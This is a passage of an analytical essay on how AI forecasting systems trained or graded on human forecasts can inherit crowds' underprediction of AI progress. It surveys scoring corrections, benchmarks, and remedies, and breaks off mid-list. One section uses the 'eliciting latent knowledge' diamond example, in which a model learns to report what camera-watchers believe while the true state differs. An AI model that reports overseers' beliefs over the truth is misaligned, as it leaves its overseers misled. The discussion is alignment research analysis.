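Developers who test the oracle on new questions that have resolved will see no problem, because most of those questions will be like the first 900. If they test it on the AI questions by comparing its answers with more human forecasts, it will also do very well. Even if they had all the outcomes, they could easily overlook an increase of 0.009 in the overall score.

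Comparing the oracle's forecasts with outcomes on the AI questions alone would make the problem obvious. If each of the 100 events has a 50% chance, the oracle will forecast 20% for each, which implies that about 20 will happen, but about 50 will. A single burst of progress could change how many happen, but a large enough sample from different periods would show the bias.

The oracle makes this mistake because it can recognize which questions are about AI. If it could not tell the two kinds apart, and all 1,000 questions had the same true probability, it would learn a bias of −0.03 on every question. Its excess error would then be 0.03² = 0.0009, a tenth as much. A more capable oracle can learn more precisely where its labelers are wrong and copy those errors. This is a practical concern because developers have already trained language models partly on human forecasts.

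### Correcting for known errors

Developers can correct for wrong labels if they know how often the labels are wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes a method for yes-or-no labels. Developers can convert probability forecasts into such labels by a random draw, so that a forecast of 20% becomes "yes" one time in five.

Let *e*₁ be the chance that the label is "no" when the true answer is "yes", and *e*₀ the chance that it is "yes" when the true answer is "no". Let *S*(*y*, 1) and *S*(*y*, 0) be the ordinary scores of forecast *y* when the event does and does not happen. The surrogate scores are

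- for a "yes" label: [(1 − *e*₀)*S*(*y*, 1) − *e*₁*S*(*y*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)
- for a "no" label: [(1 − *e*₁)*S*(*y*, 0) − *e*₀*S*(*y*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀).

Suppose labelers miss 40% of the AI milestones that happen and wrongly say "yes" to 10% of those that don't. A forecast of 70% has an ordinary Brier score of 0.09 if the milestone happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Its surrogate score is −0.23 if the label is "yes" and 0.57 if the label is "no". Surrogate scores can be negative, unlike Brier scores, but on average they equal the score the forecaster would have received from the true outcome. When the milestone happens, the label is "yes" 60% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.6 × (−0.23) + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.09. When it doesn't, the average is 0.1 × (−0.23) + 0.9 × 0.57 = 0.49.

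Surrogate scores are noisier than ordinary scores. The gap between the two surrogate scores is the ordinary gap divided by 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀. If the error rates add up to 0.5, the gap doubles, and if they add up to 0.9, it grows tenfold. Developers would need many more labels to learn the same thing. When the rates add up to 1, a label contains no information about the outcome and the formula divides by zero.

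The correction also needs the right error rates. If developers use assumed rates *a*₁ and *a*₀ with the Brier score, and labels are "yes" a fraction *q* of the time, the oracle learns

(*q* − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₁ − *a*₀),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0 or above 1.

Geopolitical questions have plenty of outcomes for measuring labelers' error rates, but using those rates to correct labels on AI questions can make an oracle less accurate. Suppose labelers are wrong 10% of the time in each direction on both topics, except that they miss half of the AI milestones that happen. A milestone with a true probability of 60% will get "yes" labels 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of the time. With the correct rates, the oracle learns (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 60%. With the geopolitical rates, it learns (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 30%. Without any correction, it would learn 34%, which is closer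 to the true probability.

The result can be even more extreme for events that labelers consider very unlikely. If they give a medal a 2.3% chance and developers assume that 5% of "no" questions get a mistaken "yes", the formula gives a negative number, so the oracle learns to predict 0%.

Liu and Chen also propose a way to estimate error rates without outcomes. They look at how often one forecaster says "yes", how often two randomly chosen forecasters both say it about the same question, and how often three do. These three frequencies determine the average error rates and the share of events that happen, if the organizers know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common true answer. In tests on human judgments and on data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores were close to those based on outcomes.

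However, the method assumes that each forecaster has the same error rates on every question, and that forecasters' mistakes are independent of each other given the true answer. Forecasters who all expect slow AI progress violate the second assumption. Suppose 40 of 100 AI milestones happen, but every forecaster predicts the same 10 of them and says "no" to the rest. Any one forecaster says "yes" 10% of the time, and any two or three all say "yes" together 10% of the time. The equations fit these rates perfectly if only 10 milestones happened and nobody made a mistake, so the method would estimate an error rate of zero even though every forecaster missed 30 of the 40.

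## Language models trained or graded on human forecasts

Developers already use human forecasts to train and grade language models, mostly on questions that resolve within months. Crowds are usually accurate on such questions, so a model that copies them tends to score well. How much of a crowd's error a model would learn on questions about AI depends on the method.

### Training examples close to the crowd

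Early systems were far less accurate than human crowds. The Autocast dataset, released in 2022, collected questions from forecasting tournaments so that researchers could compare models with the people who had answered the same questions. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original Autocast system got 65.4% of answers right, compared with 92.8% for the crowd. A later system reached only 67.9%.

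Halawi and colleagues built a stronger system around GPT-4. It searches for news articles, summarizes them, writes arguments for and against the event happening, and gives a probability. To improve it, they generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on questions that had already resolved, and kept only the forecasts with a better Brier score than the crowd's.

That filter alone would teach overconfidence, because it uses hindsight. If the crowd gave an event 60% and it happened, a reckless forecast of 99% would pass. Halawi and colleagues therefore discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, which left 13,253 examples. They trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent, using the average of the model's forecast and the crowd's as the target probability.

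These rules keep every training target within 7.5 percentage points of the crowd's forecast. If the crowd forecasts 60% and the event happens, the filter accepts forecasts between 60% and 75%, and averaging them with the crowd's 60% gives targets between 60% and 67.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the targets are between 52.5% and 60%.

Suppose developers applied the same rules to AI milestones that had a true probability of 50% but that the crowd put at 20%. Every target would be between 12.5% and 27.5%, so the average would be at least 22.5 points too low. If the model's forecasts were spread evenly around the crowd's, the upward and downward corrections would cancel and the average target would still be 20%. Outcomes help select the training examples, but this selection can correct at most a quarter of the crowd's error.

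This did little harm in the original study, because the crowd was well calibrated and questions took an average of 42 days to resolve. The final system also combined three forecasts from the trained model with three from a GPT-4 model without this training, so its answers could differ more from the crowd's. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.186 for the system without this training.

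The system's forecasts still contained some information that the crowd's lacked. An average that gave the crowd's forecast four times as much weight as the system's scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone. But the crowd was clearly more accurate than the system, so staying close to the crowd's forecasts was sensible. That reasoning weakens as models improve, and it may not apply to subjects on which the crowd is biased.

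The method also needs outcomes to decide which forecasts beat the crowd, so developers can't use it on questions that resolve in 2100.

### Market prices as a reward

Lee and colleagues propose using market forecasts more widely. They treat both the market price and the eventual outcome as imperfect evidence of an event's true probability, and they suggest several ways to train on both:

- The reward can treat a range of forecasts as correct, starting at the market price and extending 15 points toward the outcome, much like the filter that Halawi and colleagues used.
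- The model can earn its reward from outcomes but pay a penalty for moving away from the market price.
- The model can see the market price as part of the question and learn from outcomes when to depart from it.

Lee and colleagues measure the penalty by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A squared penalty is easier to calculate and shows the same trade-off. If *t* is the true probability, *m* the market price and λ the weight of the penalty, the model's best answer is

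(*t* + λ*m*) / (1 + λ).

If the true probability is 50% and the market price is 20%, the model learns 35% when λ is 1 and 44% when λ is 0.25. Training on outcomes corrects part of the market's error, but the model keeps a share λ/(1 + λ) of it. If the question has no outcome yet, only the penalty is left, and it is lowest at 20% however small λ is.

Lee and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for markets with few participants, because their prices are noisier. That is a reasonable way to handle noise, but not a bias that the markets share. If a popular market and an obscure one are both priced at 20% because of the same bias, and developers weight them 1 and 0.25, the model will learn more of the bias from the popular one. Popular markets may be less biased on average, since informed traders have more reason to correct them, but developers would have to check this for AI questions.

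A shared bias also changes how many similar events it takes for outcomes to become better labels than prices. Suppose the prices have a bias *b* and independent noise with variance σ². With *N* similar events, the average price has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*N*, and the average outcome has one of *t*(1 − *t*)/*N*. Outcomes are therefore better when

*N* > [*t*(1 − *t*) − σ²] / *b*².

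If *t* is 50%, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and the bias is 5 points, outcomes become better than forecasts after about 96 events. With a bias of 30 points, they become better after only three. The formula assumes independent outcomes, but AI milestones often arrive together, so the actual number would be higher than three. Still, developers who suspect a large bias should switch to outcomes much sooner than they would on other subjects.

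For questions that haven't resolved, Lee and colleagues suggest training on a later market price. A question asked in December could use February's price as its label, because by then forecasters have seen two more months of news. For Hypermind's forecast of the 2023 MATH score, for example, waiting from 2021 to 2022 would have reduced the label's error from 48.6 points to 5.5.

The improvement came from Minerva, which had already revealed most of the answer. A 2027 price for an event in 2100 would reflect another year of AI news, but not the news that resolves the question.

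Lee and colleagues suggest having a model make the later forecast where no market exists. This could extend training to vague questions, such as whether ChatGPT improved English teaching. They warn that an inaccurate model would produce noisy labels. A model that had already learned the crowd's bias would also pass that bias to the model trained on its labels.

### How ForecastBench scores unresolved questions

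The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* has also used crowd forecasts as temporary answers for its market questions, the half that come from forecasting sites. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored each forecast by its squared distance from the site's crowd forecast on the previous day (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Once the question resolved, an ordinary Brier score replaced that score.

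They justified this by noting that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. For a question that closes next week, the crowd is often nearly certain and usually right. But one Manifold question in the benchmark is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, so under this rule a model could be graded for years mainly on whether it agreed with current opinion.

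The original rules also gave a model the crowd's forecast for any market question it failed to answer. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the websites.

The scoring has since changed. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes an October 2025 update that adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question. For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the model's. If the market gave an event an 80% chance and it happens, the market scores 0.04. A model that forecast 90% scores 0.01, so its adjusted score is −0.03, which means it beat the market.

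The benchmark's current scores also seem to leave out unresolved questions, which were previously scored using the crowd's opinion as a temporary answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, reproduces the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 of their market questions that had resolved. The exclusion is an inference from that match rather than a rule the institute announced.

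The change removes the direct reward for agreeing with a crowd that turns out to be wrong. It also means the benchmark can't yet measure accuracy on its most distant questions. Some of its questions from databases have ten-year versions, and the first will resolve in 2034.

### Copying the crowd

A model can also score well by repeating the crowd's forecast, which may be in its training data or search results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this piggybacking in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. For example, people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If a model finds that market and gives a similar probability, we can learn little about its own judgment from its score.

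Systems on ForecastBench's main leaderboard receive a market price with each market question, so they can easily copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best language model on market questions, ahead of several newer models.

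Dominus calculated how well pure copying would do. The benchmark now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted Brier score. Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives about 50.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's test models without the market price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
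| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Copying the price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. The test models forecast much better when they saw the price, but their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse on average.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.100 for the market, but they had seen market prices too.

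A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it, because two good forecasters will often agree. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where there is little to disagree about.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared systems on 400 past ForecastBench questions with a simple rule that used no language model. The rule used the market price as its forecast where there was one, and otherwise the historical frequency of similar events. It scored 69.9 on the Brier Index. Even among strong systems, only Murphy's own, at 73.3, did significantly better overall, and its advantage on the market questions alone could easily have been chance.

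Market prices are therefore hard to beat on the questions in these benchmarks, and a model is often right to rely on them. But a model trained on such questions could learn to rely on the crowd for every topic. It would learn to rely on the crowd less for AI only if its training included enough resolved AI questions.

Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it. They note that people on forecasting sites also see the crowd's forecast but have an incentive to beat it. ForecastBench's new adjustment for market questions is similar, since a forecast that exactly matches the market on the day forecasts are due scores zero.

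### An experiment that rewarded agreement

Metaculus has tried to improve a forecasting system by rewarding agreement with the Metaculus crowd. Wilson, an engineer there, describes the experiment in *Analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting*. An automated process tried 100 prompts (written instructions for a language model) and scored the forecasts as if the crowd's probability were the true one. It then tested the few best prompts on a separate set of questions.

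Scoring against the crowd let Metaculus grade forecasts without waiting for outcomes, and it made the scores less noisy because each question had a definite probability to match. Wilson acknowledged that the method would penalize a system for forecasting better than the crowd.

The selected prompt for GPT-4.1 had matched the crowd's forecasts better than the ordinary prompt, but it scored worse on questions with real outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a later summary of Metaculus's research, reports that in a live tournament in the fall of 2025, the selected prompt earned an average of 2.76 points a question on about 350 questions, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt.

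This experiment comes close to directly testing whether crowd forecasts can substitute for outcomes, and using them led to the worse prompt being selected. That doesn't show the crowd was biased, because some of its forecasts may have been out of date, or the questions used for selection may have differed from those in the tournament. The experiment also generated one forecast per question, while Metaculus normally combines five. Metaculus hasn't tested these explanations, and part of the difference could be luck.

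A survey of people who entered systems in the same tournament gives this weak support. Among the prize winners, those who had checked their systems against the crowd's forecasts tended to score lower (correlation −0.32, p = 0.08). The survey found no such pattern when comparing winners with everyone else.

*AI forecasting in 2026* also suggests a more general reason for caution, since the best systems are now competitive with the Metaculus crowd. A weak model can learn a lot by imitating a better forecaster. Once the model is about as good, it will be right in some of the cases where the two still disagree, and training it to agree will make those forecasts worse.

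### Predicting the world or predicting the forecasters

An oracle trained on superforecasters' answers could learn to report its own estimate of an event's probability or to predict what superforecasters would say. Where superforecasters are accurate, both procedures give almost the same answers, so developers can't tell from those answers which one the oracle has learned. On AI progress, the two procedures' answers could differ greatly, and if the training labels are superforecasters' forecasts, the second procedure fits them better.

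This is a version of a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may have information that the diamond is gone while the people still see it in place. Training the AI on their answers to "Is the diamond there?" could teach it to report either what is true or what someone watching the screen would believe. Both behaviors fit the training data as long as nobody fools the people who supply the answers.

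The forecasting version is easier in one respect, because many forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. Developers can withhold some resolved AI questions from training and see whether the oracle's answers are closer to the outcomes or to what forecasters said at the time. They can't do this for a catastrophe in 2100. If an oracle is trained on outcomes for questions that resolve soon and on human forecasts for the rest, it could also fit both sets of labels by learning to predict what will happen on the first and what forecasters would say on the second.

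The problem arises only if the model can make a better estimate than the human forecasters. The institute's test models did little better than chance on market questions when they weren't given the market price, so they probably could not have improved on the crowd's forecasts. A system that forecasts about as well as superforecasters is more likely to have information about AI that its labelers missed.

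Some evidence suggests that a model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. In 2023 OpenAI researchers tested weak-to-strong training by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than they are. GPT-4 generally became more accurate than the weaker model, but less accurate than when it was trained on correct answers. When the researchers added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

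This can work because GPT-4 already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to do. A strong model is also less likely to copy mistakes if they follow no simple pattern. If labelers occasionally misread a question, the model can't easily predict which questions they will misread, so the simplest way to match most of their labels is to answer correctly.

A model can copy underprediction of AI progress much more easily than it can copy unsystematic mistakes, because it only has to recognize the subject and lower its answer. So the fact that weak-to-strong training works when mistakes are unsystematic is little reassurance that it would work for this error.

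The confidence term would also be a problem for forecasting. It suits questions with one correct answer that the model probably knows, but it would push a well-judged forecast of 60% toward certainty.

### Testing models on AI progress

Overall forecasting scores can't show whether a language model expects too little AI progress. On science and technology questions, Halawi and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.143 and the crowd had 0.114, but Brier scores don't measure whether forecasts were too high or too low. The average across all subjects is even less informative, since a 30-percentage-point bias on a tenth of the questions adds only about 0.009 to it. The gap in Brier score between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was more than twice that.

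A direct test would compare a model's average forecast on AI milestones with the share that happened. It would also compare the model's forecasts with and without the crowd's forecast in the prompt, to measure how much seeing the crowd's forecast lowers them. The safest approach is to wait for new outcomes. It is quicker to ask an older model about events after its training data ends, but Paleka and colleagues describe several ways that such tests go wrong.

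A model's training data may include information from after the cutoff its developer reports. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of events in November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between the US and Chinese presidents. (It might have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the meeting in October.) Search tools can also return pages updated after the supposed forecast date. In a test on AI progress, either kind of leak would make a model look less prone to underprediction than it is.

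The choice of questions can create the opposite error. Suppose researchers collect 100 milestones with a 2030 deadline, and a perfectly calibrated model gives each a 60% chance. By the end of 2026, 30 have happened. Another 30 will happen by the deadline, and 40 won't. If the researchers test the model then on the resolved questions, they will have only the 30 successes, because a milestone can't fail before its deadline. The model's forecasts will look 40 points too low.

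Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which either answer could be known by the time of the test. The same caution applies to human forecasts with distant deadlines. For example, LEAP's question about a Millennium Prize Problem could count against the experts at any time before its 2030 deadline, but it can't count in their favor until the deadline passes.

A model that avoids very low probabilities could also appear to predict AI progress well. Halawi and colleagues' system rarely gave very low probabilities, which they suspect was a side effect of GPT-4's safety training. Such a model might give 15% to a milestone that superforecasters gave 2%, only because it hedges, and it would score better than they did if the milestone happened. Researchers could detect this by including questions on other subjects to which superforecasters also gave about 2%. If the model gives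 15% on those as well, its higher forecasts on AI come from hedging rather than a better understanding of AI progress.

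## Ways to correct or avoid biased labels

### Shifting the labels

The simplest correction for underprediction of AI progress, adding the past error to new forecasts, can overshoot. Hypermind's crowd underpredicted the 2022 MATH score by 37.6 percentage points. Adding that error to its median forecast for 2023, 64.1%, would have produced a label of 101.7%, which is impossible. The actual score was 69.6%.

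The correction fails because the forecasters had already made it. They raised their 2023 forecast by 43 points after Minerva, so adding another 37.6 counts the same surprise twice. If old forecasts were too low by *a* and new ones are too low by *b*, adding *a* to the new ones leaves an error of *b* − *a*. This helps only if *b* is more than half of *a*. On MATH, *a* was 37.6 points, so *b* needed to be more than 18.8, but it was 5.5.

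Working with odds keeps the label below 100% but still leaves it far too high. Going from 12.7% to 50.3% multiplies the odds by about seven, and the same multiplication raises 64.1% to about 93%.

Developers could instead average the errors from several questions. The crowd's errors on its four benchmarks in 2022 averaged 11.6 points.

| Correction to Hypermind's 2023 median | MATH (actual 69.6%) | MMLU (actual 86.4%) |
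|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Add that benchmark's own 2022 error | 101.7% | 82.9% |
| Add the average 2022 error | 75.7% | 84.1% |

The average shift would have made the MATH label slightly worse and the MMLU label much better. Surrogate scoring rules for yes-or-no labels can also do harm when they use outdated error rates.

### Choosing labelers and adding trends

Developers could also give more weight to people with a good record on AI questions. For someone who initially trusted the XPT's experts and superforecasters equally, the four AI results justify weighting the experts roughly three times as heavily. The combined forecast for Olympiad gold by 2025 is then (3 × 8.6% + 2.3%) / 4 = 7.0%. This is better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but a weighted average can never exceed the highest forecast in it, so no set of weights will fix the label if every group's forecast is too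 low.

Developers also need many questions to find out which forecasters deserve more weight. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. Developers would need about 400 independent questions for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The Metaculus AI tournament had only 69 usable results, and many AI results depend on the same advances.

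Trend extrapolation can produce a number outside the range of the human forecasts. Steinhardt's trend-based figures for 2023 were about 85% on both MATH and MMLU. Averaging them with Hypermind's medians would have given about 75% and 79%, closer to the results than the medians alone. But in 2021 MATH had almost no past results to extrapolate from, and the only extrapolation its creators made, which was based on model size, implied very slow progress.

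A language model used to extrapolate a trend may follow it for too long. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested about 30 models on quantities whose accelerating growth may suddenly stop. In one test, the models saw the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, not knowing that a public health intervention would end the growth. More capable models did worse (correlation −0.62 between capability and accuracy). When growth was linear before the drop, they did better (+0.61).

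The errors came mostly from the top of the models' ranges. The more capable models raised their 90th percentiles to follow the growth but left their 10th percentiles roughly unchanged. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, giving medians about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. On forecasts about a simulated strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores but worse scores on the full range of outcomes. A Brier score can't exceed 1 however far a trend overshoots, but the error in a predicted quantity can grow without limit. Merrill and colleagues did not find this reversal for the game's two quantities that were protected from lasting decline, such as the number of technologies a player had discovered. AI benchmark records can't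 fall either, so trend labels are probably safer for them than for AI companies' revenue or spending on computing power.

### Training only on outcomes

Using only actual outcomes as labels keeps labelers' bias out of them. Developers can train a model on questions that resolve soon, in the hope that it learns forecasting skills that also work on questions about the more distant future.

Training on outcomes works over short periods. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, froze a news archive at a given date and generated questions about the following days and weeks. A separate language model with access to later news looked up the answers. After training on 5,120 such questions, a 32-billion-parameter model improved its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

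*FutureWorld* (2026) extends the method with a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day and trains models as the answers arrive. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues extend it by letting the model search for its own evidence during training. The model learned to make fewer search attempts, down from 3.8 per question to 2.25, and its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 questions it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is too small to show which model forecasts better, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

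In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset, OpenForesight, by turning about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model names an answer and gives the probability that it is right. More than 40% of the selected questions originally contained the answer, and training without fixing these leaks made the model worse. With the leaks removed, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on 302 questions from May to August 2025.

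The model's calibration also improved on tests of general knowledge and science, which it hadn't been trained on. But in a smaller experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones. If skill doesn't reliably carry over between question formats within the same few months, developers can't assume that it will carry over from forecasting next month's news to forecasting AI in 2060.

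Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that language models' forecasting ability varied sharply between domains. Giving the models recent news improved their forecasts in some domains and worsened them in others, where the models relied on rumors or gave the latest events too much weight.

Small errors in short-term forecasts can also compound into large errors over long periods. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening each month, and a model forecasts 0.5%. The error adds only 0.000025 to the model's expected Brier score on each monthly question, which is far too little for training to correct reliably. Over ten years, the true chance of at least one breakthrough is 70%, but the model's monthly forecasts imply only 45%.

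Human bias may also survive training on outcomes. These models first learned from human writing, including opinions about AI, and training on the outcomes of elections and company announcements may do little to change what they learned from those opinions.

Questions that look further ahead would help, but usable ones are hard to find. A current model probably already knows the outcome of a question asked in 2015 about 2025. Lee and colleagues suggest using past events that models remember poorly, or inventing counterfactual events. Training on questions in date order doesn't solve the problem either. As Paleka and colleagues explain, by the time the model reaches a question about June, it has already learned what happened in May, so it practices only short-range forecasting.

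### Checking forecasts for consistency

Developers can check some features of long-range forecasts without waiting for outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's probabilities fit together. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, someone could guarantee a profit by betting against both forecasts. One of the paper's measures of inconsistency is the size of that profit. Another compares the inconsistency with the random variation expected from a consistent forecaster.

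The consistency checks use ten rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Models that broke the rules less often tended to have better Brier scores on questions that had resolved. For some rules, the correlation was above 0.9. The researchers also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028.

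Training on OpenForesight made a model somewhat more consistent on these long-range questions. Chandak and colleagues report improvements of 44% and 19% on the two measures in their main text, but 15% and 4% in their detailed results. The model got much better at following some probability rules, such as those for two events both happening, but worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

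Making a model's forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a system that asks related questions and adjusts the answers to fit together better. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used in the optimization, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate.

A consistent oracle can still be badly biased. Suppose it gives fast AI progress a 10% chance, and puts the risk of some catastrophe at 5% if progress is fast and 0.5% if it isn't. To be consistent, its overall estimate of the risk must be 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%. If fast progress actually has a 60% chance and the other two estimates are right, the correct figure is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 3.2%. Both sets of numbers pass every consistency check, because those checks only compare the oracle's probabilities with one another.

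Consistency is more useful once developers have corrected one of the estimates. If new evidence raises the chance of fast progress from 10% to 60%, a consistent oracle must also change its risk estimate or one of the conditional estimates behind it. This could help with old training labels, where an outdated belief about AI progress affects forecasts on many other subjects.

### Using forecasts as evidence

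Developers can give the oracle human forecasts as inputs, along with who made each one and when, and train it to predict the actual outcomes, as Lee and colleagues suggest doing with market prices. The oracle can then learn that events superforecasters give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time when they concern elections, but more often when they concern AI.

Suppose superforecasters gave ten AI milestones a 10% chance each, and five happened. A model might start by treating superforecasters as generally reliable, with the same weight as 20 earlier forecasts of 10%, of which two came true. Its new estimate for such milestones would be (2 + 5) / (20 + 10), or 23%. If the ten milestones depended on the same few advances and contained only as much information as two independent ones, they would count as one success in two, and the estimate would be (2 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 14%. Unlike a fixed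 shift, this method can also use forecast dates to estimate whether the bias has shrunk.

A model that corrects for forecasters' bias needs outcomes on AI questions. Without them, it can't distinguish low forecasts that reflect unlikely milestones from low forecasts that reflect bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe. For a catastrophe in 2100, the oracle would have to assume that a group's reliability on AI milestones is evidence of its reliability on AI risk. The XPT's results so far provide little support for that assumption.

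Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would also treat forecasts as evidence, because it records most text as claims rather than facts. In the July 2026 version, each claim carries its author, place of publication and date, while measurements, proofs, computed results and hypotheses take a different form. The system would record "Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025" as a claim, and would have to estimate separately the probability of the hypothesis "AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025".

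To explain why someone made a claim, the system must consider whether the claim is true. For example, a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record that the page states this is accurate, but the system can give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with so much other evidence. The system can learn which sources are reliable from the details about each one.

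Bengio and colleagues expect the system to rely on facts rather than imitation because one fact can explain what many people say. The shape of the Earth, for example, helps explain what people say about it. This argument works less directly for forecasts, because a medal won in 2025 can't have caused a forecast made in 2022. To connect the two, the system would have to work out what AI research was like in 2022, how such research leads to medals, and how forecasters form their opinions.

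The design also requires future events to follow causal mechanisms that operated in the past. If forecasters have usually reacted too slowly to AI news, the system could learn this from resolved questions and allow for it in new forecasts. But if forecasters have since learned from their mistakes, the system would need to model how they learn. Otherwise it would overcorrect, much like the 37.6-point shift on MATH.

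Scientist AI is still an untested solution. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting text into records of claims and facts, but not a finished method. Their argument for accuracy assumes enough data and computing power, and they leave open whether the available data are enough to assess particular dangers.

Developers could test any oracle by asking it about a fact and about what people say about that fact, then comparing the answers. For example, they could ask it for the chance that AI reaches a milestone by 2030, then ask it to predict the superforecasters' median for the same question. If the two answers match on every AI question, including those where forecasters have a known bias, the oracle is probably just predicting the forecasters.

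### Wider uncertainty and declining to answer

An oracle that can't correct a bias could at least express less confidence. For a benchmark score, it can give a wider range. For a yes-or-no question, the nearest equivalent is to move an extreme probability toward 50%.

Moving the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold halfway to 50% gives about 26%. This improves the expected Brier score if the true probability is above 14%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. But applying the same rule to the XPT's 0.004% for natural extinction by 2100 gives 25%, which is absurd. Developers would need to know which forecasts are overconfident, and finding that out again requires outcomes.

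Another option is for the oracle to show how its answer depends on its assumptions. In the catastrophe example, it could report a risk of 5% if AI progress is fast and 0.5% if it is slow, and give the probability of fast progress separately. A reader who thinks the labelers underestimated AI progress can then recalculate the overall risk with a higher probability of fast progress.

The oracle could also decline to answer. For factual questions, Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer that has less than a 10% chance of being right with "I do not know". This makes sense when the probability refers to the model's own best guess. It would be a bad rule for yes-or-no forecasts, because a forecast of a 1% chance of catastrophe is a confident "no".

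How often a model declines to answer depends partly on its reward. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on their version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but uncertain guess added little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share to about 4%.

An oracle's confidence is a poor guide to when it should decline to answer, because a bias that all its labelers share can make it confidently wrong. Scientist AI has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues recommend that the system withhold a prediction when its approximation may be poor, but they judge overconfidence by comparing it with an ideal reasoner who has the same data. If the data would mislead the ideal reasoner too, this comparison won't detect the mistake.

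It would be safer for the oracle to answer only when similar questions have resolved. It would then decline most questions about AI catastrophe, which are among those people most want to ask. A less drastic policy is to answer but include the labelers' record. For example, the oracle could report the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction from AI and add that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later happened.

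### A test using forecasts from 2022

Developers could compare these remedies now by pretending that it is the end of 2022. They would train several versions of an oracle using only forecasts and outcomes available by then:

- one that copies the forecasts
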